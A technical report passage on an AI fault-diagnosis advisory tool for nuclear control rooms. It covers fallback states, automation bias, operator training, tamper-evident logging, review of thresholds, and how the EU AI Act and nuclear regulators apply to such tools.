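The consequences can be serious when the system controls equipment. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared two kinds of automation on a reactor simulator. In management by consent, the automation acts only if the operator approves. In management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects, so an operator who does nothing allows the action.

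The tool in the running example cannot act, but its crew could still misread its state. When the tool is restricted, a supervisor who thinks it is in its normal state may take the absence of a diagnosis as reassurance. After the tool returns to normal, an operator who missed the change may ignore a correct diagnosis.

The tool should therefore always show its state in words, in the same place on the screen, and signal a return to normal as clearly as it signals a fallback. Someone should also announce the change aloud, because an operator at the far end of the control room may not be able to read the tool's screen. In the Halden study, crews typically detected a failed instrument after one person had drawn everyone's attention to it.

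Fewer states would also reduce confusion. If simulator trials showed that crews often mixed up the restricted and withdrawn states, designers could merge them and remove the trend graphs. The crew would lose little, because the conventional displays show the same measurements.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, can lead to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation did not warn them, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. The faulty thermometer in the running example could cause an error of commission if the crew followed the loss-of-cooling procedure without checking the cooling flow, which was normal.

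Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine and aviation. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, summarises it in a conference paper about the use of AI by people who review nuclear safety documents:

| People | Automated advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in several studies | Guidance from decision-support systems | In 6 to 11% of cases, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one |
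| Medical residents reading heart traces | Deliberately wrong interpretations | Accuracy fell from 57% to 48% |
| Clinicians in 13 US states | Systematically biased AI predictions | Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points |
| Pilots in a cockpit simulator | A false engine alert | Pilots shut down the engine after saying beforehand that they would not |

The pilots' result is a reason not to rely on interviews, because operators may sincerely say they would check the tool's diagnosis first and then not do so in an emergency.

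In the study across 13 states, accurate AI predictions raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points. Using the smallest gain (2.9 points) and the largest loss (11.3 points), the AI would lower average accuracy only if it was wrong in more than about 20 per cent of cases (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time could therefore improve average accuracy and still make crews worse at the events it gets wrong, and in a control room one of those events could matter more than many small gains.

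Adding explanations to the biased AI's predictions did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The table of entry conditions in Cho and Lee's interface may work better because it does not depend on the model's own reasoning.

These results may not apply to nuclear control rooms. An earlier review of many experiments concluded that more automation improves routine performance but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this prediction with expert operators on a full-scope nuclear simulator and found no such trade-off. However, those operators were performing control tasks, and a wrong diagnosis may affect a crew differently.

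Watkins and colleagues had participants work as reactor operators in three-person crews and follow emergency procedures. More automation did not consistently reduce the participants' workload. In some scenarios, management by exception increased workload, particularly in simpler tasks, but it also sped up some responses. Participants' general trust in automation, measured before the test, predicted how they used the automation. Two operators with the same training may therefore rely on the same tool to different degrees.

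One precaution is for a member of the crew to make an independent diagnosis. Stein recommends this for important findings in document reviews, where a qualified person would form a first opinion before seeing the AI's answer. In a control room, the shift technical advisor could do it. The benefit is easy to see in the running example, in which the crew has 600 seconds. Suppose the tool shows a wrong diagnosis after 30 seconds, the crew follows it, and a monitor withdraws it at 150 seconds. If the crew then needs 60 seconds to switch to the conventional displays, 330 to diagnose the fault and 180 to act, they finish at

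150 + 60 + 330 + 180 = 720 seconds

which is two minutes too late. If the advisor had started a separate diagnosis at the first alarm, the crew could still have finished in time.

This task must be assigned to the advisor by name. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at catching problems the automation had missed, perhaps because each member assumed someone else was checking. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. A supervisor's routine acknowledgement of the tool's status at turnover is therefore unlikely to prevent over-reliance.

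### Losing help during an event

The closest precedent for a sudden fallback comes from a plant that was adding computer-based emergency procedures to its control room. The software collected plant data, checked the logic of each step and kept track of the crew's place in the procedure. One or two people could then carry out procedures that had needed three, and the shift supervisor could concentrate on planning and diagnosis.

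Roth and O'Hara observed crews training on a full-scope simulator. In one simulated disturbance, the crews lost the computer-based procedures and went back to paper procedures and conventional displays. Using the procedures again took three people. All the crews managed the change successfully.

The NRC cautions that the failure came early in the event, before the crews had got far into the procedures. It also notes that the crews were still new to the software, so losing it returned them to a familiar way of working. People who had used it for years might have found the change much harder. The NRC's account gives no times or error counts, so it does not show how much the loss slowed the crews down.

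The study still has two lessons for the advisory tool. First, a fallback can change who does what, so the crew should agree on their roles in advance. For example, the supervisor could assign one operator to the alarm procedures and another to checking the key readings. Second, if the procedure is open only on the tool's screen, a fallback could remove the procedure, and the crew's place in it, along with the diagnosis. The tool should therefore open the procedure in a separate system or direct the crew to the paper copy.

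The outcome was much worse at a chemical plant whose overloaded control computer stopped updating the screens without warning during a disturbance. Unlike the procedure crews, who knew they had lost their software, the plant's operators did not know their readings were old. They kept moving valves while they waited for the readings to respond, until some valves were fully open or fully closed. This made the disturbance worse and led to an emergency shutdown.

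### Keeping the skill to work alone

Crews may gradually get worse at diagnosing faults if the tool usually does it for them. When they lose the tool, they have to work out what is happening in the plant while also taking over an unfamiliar task. The NRC describes the same difficulty with automatic control systems, where operators lose track of both the automation and the equipment it controls.

Ordinary operation will not give crews enough practice at diagnosing events without the tool. If a plant has six abnormal events a year, shared among five crews, each crew handles 1.2 a year. If the tool is in safe mode 1 per cent of the time, a crew will face an event without it about once in 83 years. Even if the tool were in safe mode during 10 per cent of events, that would happen only about once in eight years. Switching the tool off on quiet shifts would not help much, because there would be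 nothing to diagnose.

Operators therefore have to practise in the simulator. Under NRC guidance, training should teach them how digital systems can fail, how to recognise a failure on the displays, how to move to backup systems and how to return afterwards. It should also cover how a failure changes each person's role. Stein reports that in aviation, deliberately exposing people to automation failures reduces over-reliance more than just warning them that failures are possible. There is also some evidence that practising a task manually makes it easier to recover when automation fails, but the study the NRC cites for this was of students learning air traffic control.

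Operators also need to understand the software. The NRC (1993) described several cases in which systems became inoperable because technicians and operators did not understand the software-based equipment well enough. At Salem, a few wrong keystrokes made a system inoperable.

In a hypothetical schedule, a crew that runs 40 simulated events a year could have the tool throughout 20, work without it in 12 and lose it partway through eight. Instructors should vary when the crew loses the tool, because a loss before the first diagnosis is much easier to handle than one after ten minutes of following its advice. In some events, the tool should stay on and give a wrong diagnosis that no monitor catches. No study has established how often crews need such practice.

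A trial could test how operators notice a fallback and carry on without the tool. Each crew would face similar events under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool working, and with the tool withdrawn partway through. Researchers would record how long each crew took to mention the fallback and to reach the right procedure, and how many wrong actions they took. Comparing the first and third conditions would show whether losing the tool is worse than never having had it.

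Such a trial needs more crews than most studies have had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of d seconds at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about

n = 7.85 · (s / d)²

crews, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between a crew's times in the two conditions. If s is 90 seconds and the researchers want to detect a difference of 60, they need 18 crews. Halden had two. Idaho National Laboratory tested an operator support system that works with PRO-AID in two simulator studies with three licensed crews. A single plant may have only five or six crews, so several plants with similar control rooms would have to take part. If all 18 crews noticed the fallback within a minute, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of crews that would miss it would still be about 15 per cent.

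## What should be logged, and who reviews it?

The plant should record each fallback in enough detail that an engineer who was not in the control room can work out what the tool, its monitors and the crew did. It also has to sample the tool's normal advice, because a log of fallbacks contains only the cases in which a monitor reacted. Control-room crews already keep a chronological log of important events, and plants already investigate problems through corrective action programmes. Using the log and these programmes for an AI tool is a proposal, and the record below is an invented example.

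### A complete fallback record

In the running example, the plant is at full power when one thermometer on the cooling line jumps from 41 to 51 °C. The second thermometer still reads 41 °C. After three failed checks in a row, the tool enters the restricted state and software writes this record:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Readings 14:00:20, model start 14:00:24, answer 14:00:26, all on the plant's clock | Did the fallback come before or after the first alarm? |
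| Plant mode | 100 per cent power, steady, no trip; one cooling pump out for maintenance | Was the plant inside the tool's operating envelope? |
| Versions | Model 3.2, thresholds 14, input software 5.1, procedure table 27, with checksums | Can engineers rerun the same software? |
| Inputs | Pointer to 200 archived signals, 13:55:20 to 14:00:20 | What information did the tool have? |
| Answer | Loss of cooling, confidence score 0.97 | What would the crew have seen without the monitors? |
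| Monitored values | Thermometer difference 10 °C (limit 5); score 0.97 (minimum 0.90); data age 4 s (limit 10); response time 2 s (limit 20); entry conditions: high temperature met, low flow not met | Which checks failed, and which came close? |
| Rule | Thermometer agreement and entry conditions, third failure in a row | Why did the tool change state? |
| Screen | 14:00:06 "Result withheld"; 14:00:26 "Diagnosis unavailable: cooling thermometers disagree", with trends of 198 signals | What could the crew know, and when? |
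| Crew | 14:00:45 operator announces the fallback; 14:03 crew confirms normal flow; 14:20 local gauge reads 41 °C | Did anyone notice, and what did they rely on? |
| Return | 17:40 supervisor presses reset after technicians replace the thermometer and the checks pass for five minutes | Who restored the advice, and on what grounds? |

The clocks in the tool and the alarm system have to be synchronized, or the record can reverse the order of events. Suppose an alarm sounded at 14:00:10 and the tool went into fallback 16 seconds later, at 14:00:26. If the tool's clock were 20 seconds slow, the record would put the fallback at 14:00:06, before the alarm.

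The logged versions and inputs let engineers test explanations for a wrong diagnosis. First they rerun the model on the archived readings. A deterministic model should again give a loss of cooling with a score of 0.97, and a different answer would point to a fault in the installation. Then they change the faulty reading from 51 back to 41 °C and rerun the model. If the answer becomes "no abnormal condition", the thermometer caused the wrong diagnosis. Without such evidence, the cause may stay unclear. Dai and colleagues name several possible causes when a model they call a black box gets worse, including drifting data, hidden constraint violations and a type of failure missing from the training data.

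Engineers should also be able to use the logged model version to find the data the model was trained on. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving datasets and training runs unique identifiers, so that engineers can trace an unwanted answer back to the training data.

A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the log needs to include the full text of the request and reply, the model's settings and every document it retrieved. For the assistant at CERN, Mermer and colleagues plan to keep a history of changes to the document collection for later investigations. Without that history, an engineer might not be able to find a passage the model used if someone has since deleted it.

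The monitored values can show whether a fallback depended on a single threshold. Here the entry conditions failed as well, so the tool would have entered safe mode even if the thermometer limit had been 15 °C.

Many logging schemes would not record what the screen showed or how the crew responded. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough where people work with AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. It proposes a minimum record of the interaction. In a control room, such a record could distinguish a crew that saw a wrong diagnosis and rejected it from a crew that never looked at the screen, two cases that look the same in the model's log.

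Mermer and colleagues would log every operator command and compare it with the assistant's recommendations. This shows what operators did but not why, since an operator may open the suggested procedure because of the tool or because of an alarm. A short note from the crew can give the reason. The crew should write it once the event is under control, and software should fill in the rest of the log.

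### Storage, alteration and retention

Like the watchdog, the log should be on a separate computer. The monitors should send their entries directly to that computer and keep a local copy until it confirms receipt. If entries are numbered in sequence, a gap in the numbers shows that an entry is missing.

The display should send the log a record of what it actually showed, because a log of the commands sent to the display would contain "Diagnosis unavailable" even if the screen had frozen on the previous result.

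To protect the log against alteration, software can chain the records together. It calculates a checksum for each record from the record's own contents and the checksum before it:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), record_n)

where H is the function that calculates the checksum. Suppose someone edits record 40 so that the thermometer difference reads 4 °C instead of 10. The checksum of record 40 no longer matches. If they recalculate it, record 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

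A person with full access could still recalculate the whole chain or delete the latest records. The plant can guard against this by copying the newest checksum into the crew's own log at each turnover, so that a forger would have to change both. Staff should enter corrections as new records and leave the old ones in place. The chain proves only that a record has not changed since the software wrote it, not that the monitor measured the correct value.

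Logging every result, not only the fallbacks, takes little storage. The tool reads 200 signals for each of its 4,320 results per shift, or 864,000 values. At 8 bytes each and two shifts a day, that is about 5 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. The plant should keep the exact readings. Archives often save space by storing a value only when it has changed by a set amount, and rerunning the tool on that reduced data may give a different answer.

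How long to keep the records depends on which comparisons engineers want to make. Many reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, and the readings change as the fuel ages, so comparing the same point in two fuel cycles takes up to four years of data. The simplest approach would be to keep the fallback records for as long as the tool is in service, along with every old version of the model, because a version number in a record is of little use if nobody can run that version. Operators' names are more sensitive than plant readings, and the record can usually give the person's role instead.

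### What a log of fallbacks cannot contain

A log of fallbacks covers only half of the possible outcomes:

| | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was sound | False fallback: in the log | Normal operation: not in the log |
| Advice was unsound | Correct fallback: in the log | Missed fault: not in the log |

If a monitor stops working, the log gets shorter and the tool appears to have improved. Engineers discovered the loss of alarms at Callaway only by reviewing plant data, and finding a missed fault in the advisory tool would require a similar review.

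Engineers can start with events they know about from other sources. Whenever one of the 20 conditions appears in the crew's log or a maintenance report, they look up what the tool showed at the time. When technicians find a faulty instrument, the engineers look up what the tool diagnosed while the reading was wrong. A plant with six abnormal events a year can review them all. Engineers should also check every named fault the tool displayed, since these are rare on a quiet shift.

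That leaves the thousands of "no abnormal condition" results, which engineers can sample at regular intervals. Sampling one result an hour gives 12 per shift and will include any error that lasts a full hour, but an error that lasts ten minutes has a one in six chance of appearing. At one minute per result, an engineer would spend about 146 hours a year reviewing them, so software should first compare each sampled result with the active alarms and the crew's log and pass on only the mismatches.

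Results just inside a threshold deserve attention too. Dai and colleagues note that organisations with very reliable operations learn from near misses. If the two thermometers differed by 4.8 °C for most of a week, the fallback log would not record it, even though an instrument might be about to fail.

These reviews also give a rough measure of how well the monitors work. Suppose that over two years engineers find 12 unsound diagnoses, nine of which the monitors had stopped. The catch rate is 75 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 43 to 95 per cent. The true rate may be lower, because the 12 don't include unsound advice that the monitors missed and that left no other trace.

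### Four layers of review

The people who know most about the event are usually not those who can judge the model, so the review needs several layers. This division of work is a proposal for the running example:

| Reviewer | When | What they look at | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews | Shift turnover | Fallbacks since the last turnover and the tool's present state | Whether any current action relies on withdrawn advice |
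| Shift manager | Same shift | Fallbacks during an event, repeated fallbacks, wrong advice that reached the screen | Whether the tool stays in service |
| System engineer | Weekly | All records, sampled normal advice, trends | The cause, and whether to propose a change |
| Corrective action programme | Within days of a report | Wrong advice shown, failed monitors, adverse trends | Priority, investigation, remedy and who is responsible |

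**Crews** report and classify each fallback. In the CERN proposal, operators would mark every suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect. A nuclear crew would also need a "not yet known" option, because whether a suggestion was correct may depend on what technicians find the next day.

The form should have separate questions for whether the advice was sound and whether the fallback was a nuisance. In the example, the plant was healthy throughout and the fallback interrupted the crew's work, so an operator might call it a false alarm. But the withheld diagnosis was wrong, and the monitors worked as intended.

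Adelard warns that operators may have to supervise an AI and diagnose its faults as they emerge, which is a lot to ask of a crew that is also diagnosing the plant. At shift turnover, the crew need only report what they saw.

The shift manager can take the tool out of service without waiting for an explanation. This precaution causes little disruption on a quiet shift. During an event, the manager should also ask whether anyone has already acted on the tool's advice.

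**The system engineer**, who looks after the tool from week to week, can see patterns across crews. For example, the engineer can see that the same thermometer caused five fallbacks when each of five crews saw only one. The engineer also checks the crews' classifications against what technicians found.

Nuclear plants have an established corrective action programme, in which staff report a problem, a group ranks it by importance, and the plant assigns someone to correct it. In the US, the quality-assurance rules in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 require plants to promptly identify and correct conditions adverse to quality. For significant conditions, plants must also find the cause and prevent a repeat. The rules cover safety-related equipment, which probably excludes an advisory tool, but a plant can use the same programme for other equipment.

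Not every fallback needs a report. At one fallback per ten shifts, the plant would have 73 a year, many with simple causes. The faulty thermometer should get a report because other instruments may have the same fault. Replacing the thermometer corrects the immediate problem, but investigators should also find out why it failed and whether other thermometers of the same type or from the same calibration could fail the same way.

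### Testing for a trend

Suppose one fallback per ten shifts is normal for the tool, and the system engineer counts five in the last 20 shifts. The expected number is two. If fallbacks happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k fallbacks is

P(k) = e^(−2) · 2^k / k!

The chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 fallbacks add up to 94.7 per cent, so the chance of five or more is 5.3 per cent.

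| Fallbacks in 20 shifts | Chance of at least this many at the normal rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 5.3% |
| 6 | 1.7% |

Five fallbacks in a block of 20 shifts are a good reason to read the records closely, but they do not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that something has changed. A year has about 36 such blocks, so a tool that never changed would still reach five about twice a year. The test detects a doubled fallback rate only 37 per cent of the time. If the rate doubled in one block out of 20, about 27 per cent of the test's signals would be genuine.

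The same figure means that the test misses a doubled rate in 63 per cent of blocks. A test over 60 shifts detects more, but the engineer has to wait 30 days instead of ten. The expected number is then six, and a limit of 11 detects a doubled rate 65 per cent of the time and gives a false signal about 4 per cent of the time. The plant could run both tests, but it would get more false signals.

Fallbacks also tend to cluster, as false rejections do. At the same average rate, the chance of five or more fallbacks in 20 shifts would be 8 per cent if they always came in pairs and 33 per cent if they came in groups of five. The engineer should therefore count separate causes where possible, so that five fallbacks from one loose cable in one afternoon count as one problem.

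The normal rate is an estimate. If it comes from ten fallbacks in 100 shifts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8 per ten shifts, and the chance of five or more in 20 shifts would then be about 30 per cent. Fallbacks may also be more frequent during a fortnight of power changes than during one at steady power, even if the tool has not changed.

An unusually low number of fallbacks can also be a warning. At the usual rate, there is a 14 per cent chance of no fallbacks in 20 shifts, which is unremarkable, but only a 1.8 per cent chance of none in 40 shifts. The tool may have improved, or a monitor may have stopped working. The safe-mode trial in the shift test can help to tell which.

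The engineer can't tell from the count whether the threshold is right. Before proposing any remedy, the engineer has to read the five records and find out which rule caused each fallback and whether the withheld advice was sound.

### Why operators do not adjust the thresholds

Staff will feel pressure to loosen a threshold that often triggers fallback. Suppose all five fallbacks came from the thermometer check, with readings that differed by 5.2 to 6.1 °C. Raising the limit from 5 to 6.5 °C would have prevented all five, and a supervisor could make that change in seconds if the software allowed it.

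In the earlier simulator example, the diagnosis became wrong when the bias reached 7 °C, so raising the limit from 5 °C to 6.5 °C would cut the margin from 2 °C to 0.5 °C. If one thermometer is slowly drifting, the difference between the readings will soon pass 6.5 °C too, and someone will ask for another increase. Each increase looks small compared with the previous limit, so reviewers should compare every request with the original reason for the limit.

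The fallback log makes this pressure worse. Crews experience each false fallback, and the engineer can count them in the log, but the faults that a looser threshold would miss don't appear there.

Operators should therefore report and classify fallbacks, while thresholds change only through the plant's engineering change process. For the thermometer limit, the process could go like this:

1. Technicians check both thermometers. If one is faulty, they repair it and the threshold stays the same.
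2. If both are sound, the engineer looks for a physical reason for the difference, such as their positions on the pipe.
3. The engineer reruns the recorded plant data and the simulated faults with the proposed limit, and counts both the false fallbacks it prevents and the faults it misses.
4. A second engineer, who did not propose the change, reviews the result.
5. The plant installs the new limit under a new version number, repeats the shift test and tells the crews.

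The third step may show that no limit works well. If healthy thermometers differ by up to 6 °C and a bias of 7 °C causes a wrong diagnosis, the plant needs better thermometers or a model that depends less on temperature readings.

Tightening a threshold needs the same process because it can cause more false fallbacks and leave the crew without sound advice. The trend test must also restart after either change, since the old normal rate no longer applies.

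A formal change can take weeks, and crews may learn to ignore the notice during that time. Until the change is ready, the plant could leave the tool in safe mode without loosening the limit. It could also withhold only the diagnoses that depend on the two thermometers, if designers have built and tested that option in advance.

The crews' classifications should go to the engineer and not directly into the model. A model that learned directly from the operators' feedback would avoid the paperwork, but nobody would review the changes. Adelard acknowledges that learning in service can help a system adapt to new conditions. However, the plant would have to show that every possible change in the system's behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

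### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. This requirement does not yet apply, and it may never cover a tool that diagnoses reactor faults.

Article 12 of the Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the user monitor the system in operation. The Act lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so a plant would have to choose its own. The record above would serve all these purposes.

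According to the Future of Life Institute, providers must retain the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. If there were one fallback per ten shifts, six months of logs would cover only about 36 fallbacks and part of a fuel cycle.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

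Annex III has no category for nuclear plants, but it covers safety components in the supply of electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarizes the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to this summary, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it is a safety component, its use concerns the management and operation of the infrastructure, and a government has designated the user as a critical entity. Governments had to identify these entities by 17 July 2026, according to IEA's *Directive 2022/2557 on the resilience of critical entities*.

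Under a recital of the directive behind these designations, electricity generation can include the parts of a nuclear plant that transmit electricity, but not the specifically nuclear elements, which other treaties and laws cover. A tool for the plant's switchyard might therefore fall under the AI Act, while one that diagnoses faults in the reactor's cooling probably would not. This is an inference, because the recital interprets the directive, not the AI Act.

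It is also uncertain whether an advisory tool counts as a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger any of these. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance do not qualify. The plant could argue that the tool is not a safety component because it only assists the crew, who make the decisions, and a separate system shuts the reactor down. But the tool's purpose is to help the crew deal with faults, and a wrong diagnosis could delay the right action.

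The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page has examples that support both views. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdown procedures. But it excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, because the warning only adds to the operator's options. The tool in the running example resembles both systems, and none of the electricity examples involves nuclear power.

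Tools already in service on 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The amending regulation does not specify whether a retrained model or a new threshold counts as a significant change. If a plant's tool is high-risk, its owner could therefore have a reason to delay a needed correction. The engineering change process should record the legal question separately from the safety case for the change.

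## What do nuclear regulators ask of such a tool?

Nuclear regulators mostly expect a plant to apply existing rules to an AI advisory tool and to show that the plant stays safe when the tool is wrong. The documents on AI described here, published since 2024, are principles, research and reports on exercises, and none is binding. A plant must still comply with its licence and national law, which were mostly written without AI in mind.

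### Working from standards that do not mention AI

The closest match to the advisory tool is an example in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC). In the example, a plant wants to install an AI system in the control room to help operators make decisions. The regulators say no specific standard covers this. They would expect the plant to choose the most appropriate existing standards, then do a gap analysis to find where those standards cannot be applied because of something peculiar to AI. The plant can address the remaining risk with AI-based techniques or with conventional systems that the standards fully cover.

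The regulators list standards that could apply, many of them from two standards bodies, the IEC and the IEEE. For the running example, a gap analysis might begin like this (the gaps are invented):

| Question | Existing standard or guidance | Gap for the fault classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How important is the function to safety? | IEC 61226, on classification | The harm from wrong advice depends on how the crew responds |
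| Is the software sound? | IEC 62138, on software for less critical functions | Nobody has specified the right answer for every combination of 200 signals |
| Does the control room work as intended? | IEC 61771, on verifying control-room design | Crews need trials with wrong advice as well as with none |
| Is the display clear? | NUREG-0700 | A confidence score looks like a probability but may not be one |
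| Are changes under control? | IEEE 828, on configuration management | The model can get worse although no file has changed |

Comparing the two thermometers is a good example of how a conventional system could close a gap. The comparison contains no trained model, so engineers can specify and test it under the existing software standards. The regulators favour this approach in general and suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. They also warn that AI may be the wrong choice if it complicates an otherwise simple system.

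The paper lists questions about trust between people and AI: how the AI monitors itself, how anyone recognises that a person needs to step in, how the handover works, and when the AI can have control back. An advisory tool never has control, but a plant has to answer the same questions about the tool's advice. In the running example, the answers are the monitors, the safe-mode notice, the two forms of safe mode and the reset rules. The regulators add that AI systems may need alarms for questionable performance, but set no thresholds, response times or test intervals.

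### Autonomy and consequence

The three regulators sort AI systems by how independently they act and how much harm a failure could do:

| | AI assists a person | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region one | Region two |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region three | Region four |

In region three, people can check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. A hidden error could still do serious harm, so the regulators want a robust process for checking. In region four, there may not be time to check, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage.

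The tool in the running example belongs on the left of the table because it cannot operate equipment. Its row depends on the diagnosis. If the tool wrongly reports a high water level in the condenser, the crew may lose a few minutes, so that diagnosis falls in region one. Missing a leaking steam generator tube could have much worse consequences, so that diagnosis falls in region three. The plant should probably treat the whole tool as region three unless it limits the tool to minor conditions.

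Lack of time can push even an advisory tool towards region four. In the earlier example, the crew had 600 seconds and could spend 60 of them checking an answer that arrived after 30. With only 550 seconds, they would have 10 seconds for the check. That is too short to compare a diagnosis with a procedure's entry conditions, so the crew would in effect be following the tool without checking it, although a person would still formally make the decision.

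### Why a "non-safety" tool can affect safety

Nuclear plants routinely rank each function by how much safety depends on it. This safety classification determines how strictly engineers must design, test and document the equipment. The IEC's scheme has categories A, B and C, with A the most important. In the US, the main division is between safety-related equipment and everything else. The system that trips the reactor is in the top class under either scheme. An advisory tool with no control over equipment would probably be in a low class or in none.

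According to CNSC, ONR and NRC, the classification of an AI tool depends partly on whether the tool could create a software fault or overlook one that is already there, and on whether people have another way to check its output. The tool in the running example cannot introduce a fault but can miss one, and people can usually verify its output by other means.

A low safety class means less testing and paperwork, but it does not make a wrong answer less harmful. The regulators give the example of an AI system that decides which maintenance on a plant's turbine is unnecessary. This software would not be considered a safety system, but if it cuts too much maintenance, the turbine may trip more often, and each turbine trip can lead to a reactor trip that puts avoidable demands on the safety systems.

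In the control room, the tool can affect safety more directly, through the operator. Adelard points out that even when diagnostic software cannot trip the plant, an operator interprets its output and may act on it. The low class also depends on the crew's ability to verify the advice, which can weaken as the tool improves. Stein describes evidence that experts who work with very accurate automation check less for themselves and consider fewer explanations.

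Classification can also extend to the tool's instruments. The International Atomic Energy Agency's September 2025 technical report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, advises plants to reassess the class of any sensor that is important to a safety-significant AI system. The second thermometer on the cooling line may once have been only a convenience for operators, but if the plant now relies on it to stop wrong diagnoses, it may need more frequent calibration.

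### Three ways to argue that the tool is acceptable

UK law requires plants to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which broadly means until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. In its 2026 report for the UK regulator, Adelard sets out three claims a plant could make about an AI component. The first is that the component's failure is tolerable because a wrong output would not cause a hazard. The second is that a wrong output could cause a hazard, but other components or people prevent that hazard. The third is that the AI introduces some risk but removes a greater one. A plant can use different claims for different hazards.

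To make the first claim for the running example, engineers would have to show that every wrong answer is harmless. The tool can give 21 answers, and the plant can be in 21 states if only one condition occurs at a time, so there are 21 × 20 = 420 ways to be wrong. Engineers could work through all of them and run the worst on a simulator.

Fallback gives limited support for this claim. If crews manage well while the tool is in safe mode, that shows that losing the advice is tolerable, but not that wrong advice is. The clinicians in the earlier study made worse decisions with wrong advice than with none. Simulator trials therefore need some events in which the monitors are off and the wrong diagnosis stays on the screen. Even if every wrong answer were harmless, the plant would still have to show that the tool is useful, because, as Adelard points out, a random number generator with suitable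 limits on its output would also be harmless.

The second claim suits fallback best, since the monitors and the crew are the components that prevent the hazard. The evidence would include the share of simulated faults that the monitors catch, the results of the safe-mode trials, and the time crews take to recover. Suppose the tool misdiagnoses 5 per cent of events, the monitors catch 80 per cent of those errors, and the crew rejects half of the rest. The crew then acts on wrong advice in

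0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.5 per cent of events

This is probably too optimistic, because the errors that get past the monitors are likely to be the most plausible ones. If the crew rejects only one in ten of them, the figure rises to 0.9 per cent. The plant therefore has to measure how often crews reject wrong advice. According to the IAEA report, a person who accepts every recommendation is not working as a backstop.

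For the third claim, the plant has to compare the tool with the alternatives. In the earlier illustration, crews succeeded in 95 per cent of events with correct advice, 80 per cent with none and 60 per cent with wrong advice. With the same tool and monitors, and with simple conventional rules that are wrong on 10 per cent of events, the results would be:

| What the crew has | Events handled correctly |
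|---|---|
| No tool | 80% |
| Conventional rules | 91.5% |
| AI without monitors | 93.3% |
| AI with monitors that reject 2% of correct diagnoses | 93.8% |
| AI with monitors that reject 10% of correct diagnoses | 92.6% |

The AI with good monitors is almost 14 percentage points better than no tool, but only 2.3 points better than the conventional rules. Adelard doubts that a plant could justify an AI system that is only marginally better on some inputs, particularly if it fails in new ways.

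Good monitors add only half a point to the average, but they cut the share of events in which the crew sees a wrong diagnosis from 5 to 1 per cent. Fallback records from real and simulated events would show whether the monitors are worth having or reject too many correct diagnoses.

### What other documents add on fallback

Four other projects deal with monitoring or fallback. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has published findings from the first cycle of RegLab, the exercise on a hypothetical anomaly detector for real-time plant data. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project in which UK regulators and nuclear companies worked through two planned uses of AI. The IAEA report covers AI across the nuclear power industry. In October 2024, the NRC published a Southwest Research Institute study of how well NRC regulations and guides fit AI. Nuclear Engineering International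 has summarised the study.

| Source | Does it bind anyone? | Monitoring | Fallback | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNSC, ONR and NRC | No, it is neither a requirement nor guidance | Monitor the AI and the plant continuously | Plan the handover and the return | Train them to recognise AI failures |
| OECD Nuclear Energy Agency | No, it reports on an exercise | Give reasons that others can audit | Keep several layers of defence | Improve training for users |
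| ONR | No, it is not a formal regulatory position | Look for drift and revalidate where needed | Make sure early systems "fail safely" | Tell them when to intervene |
| IAEA | No, it is expert advice without member states' consensus | Set performance measures and thresholds | Alert operators and possibly switch to a safe mode | Practise taking over in drills |
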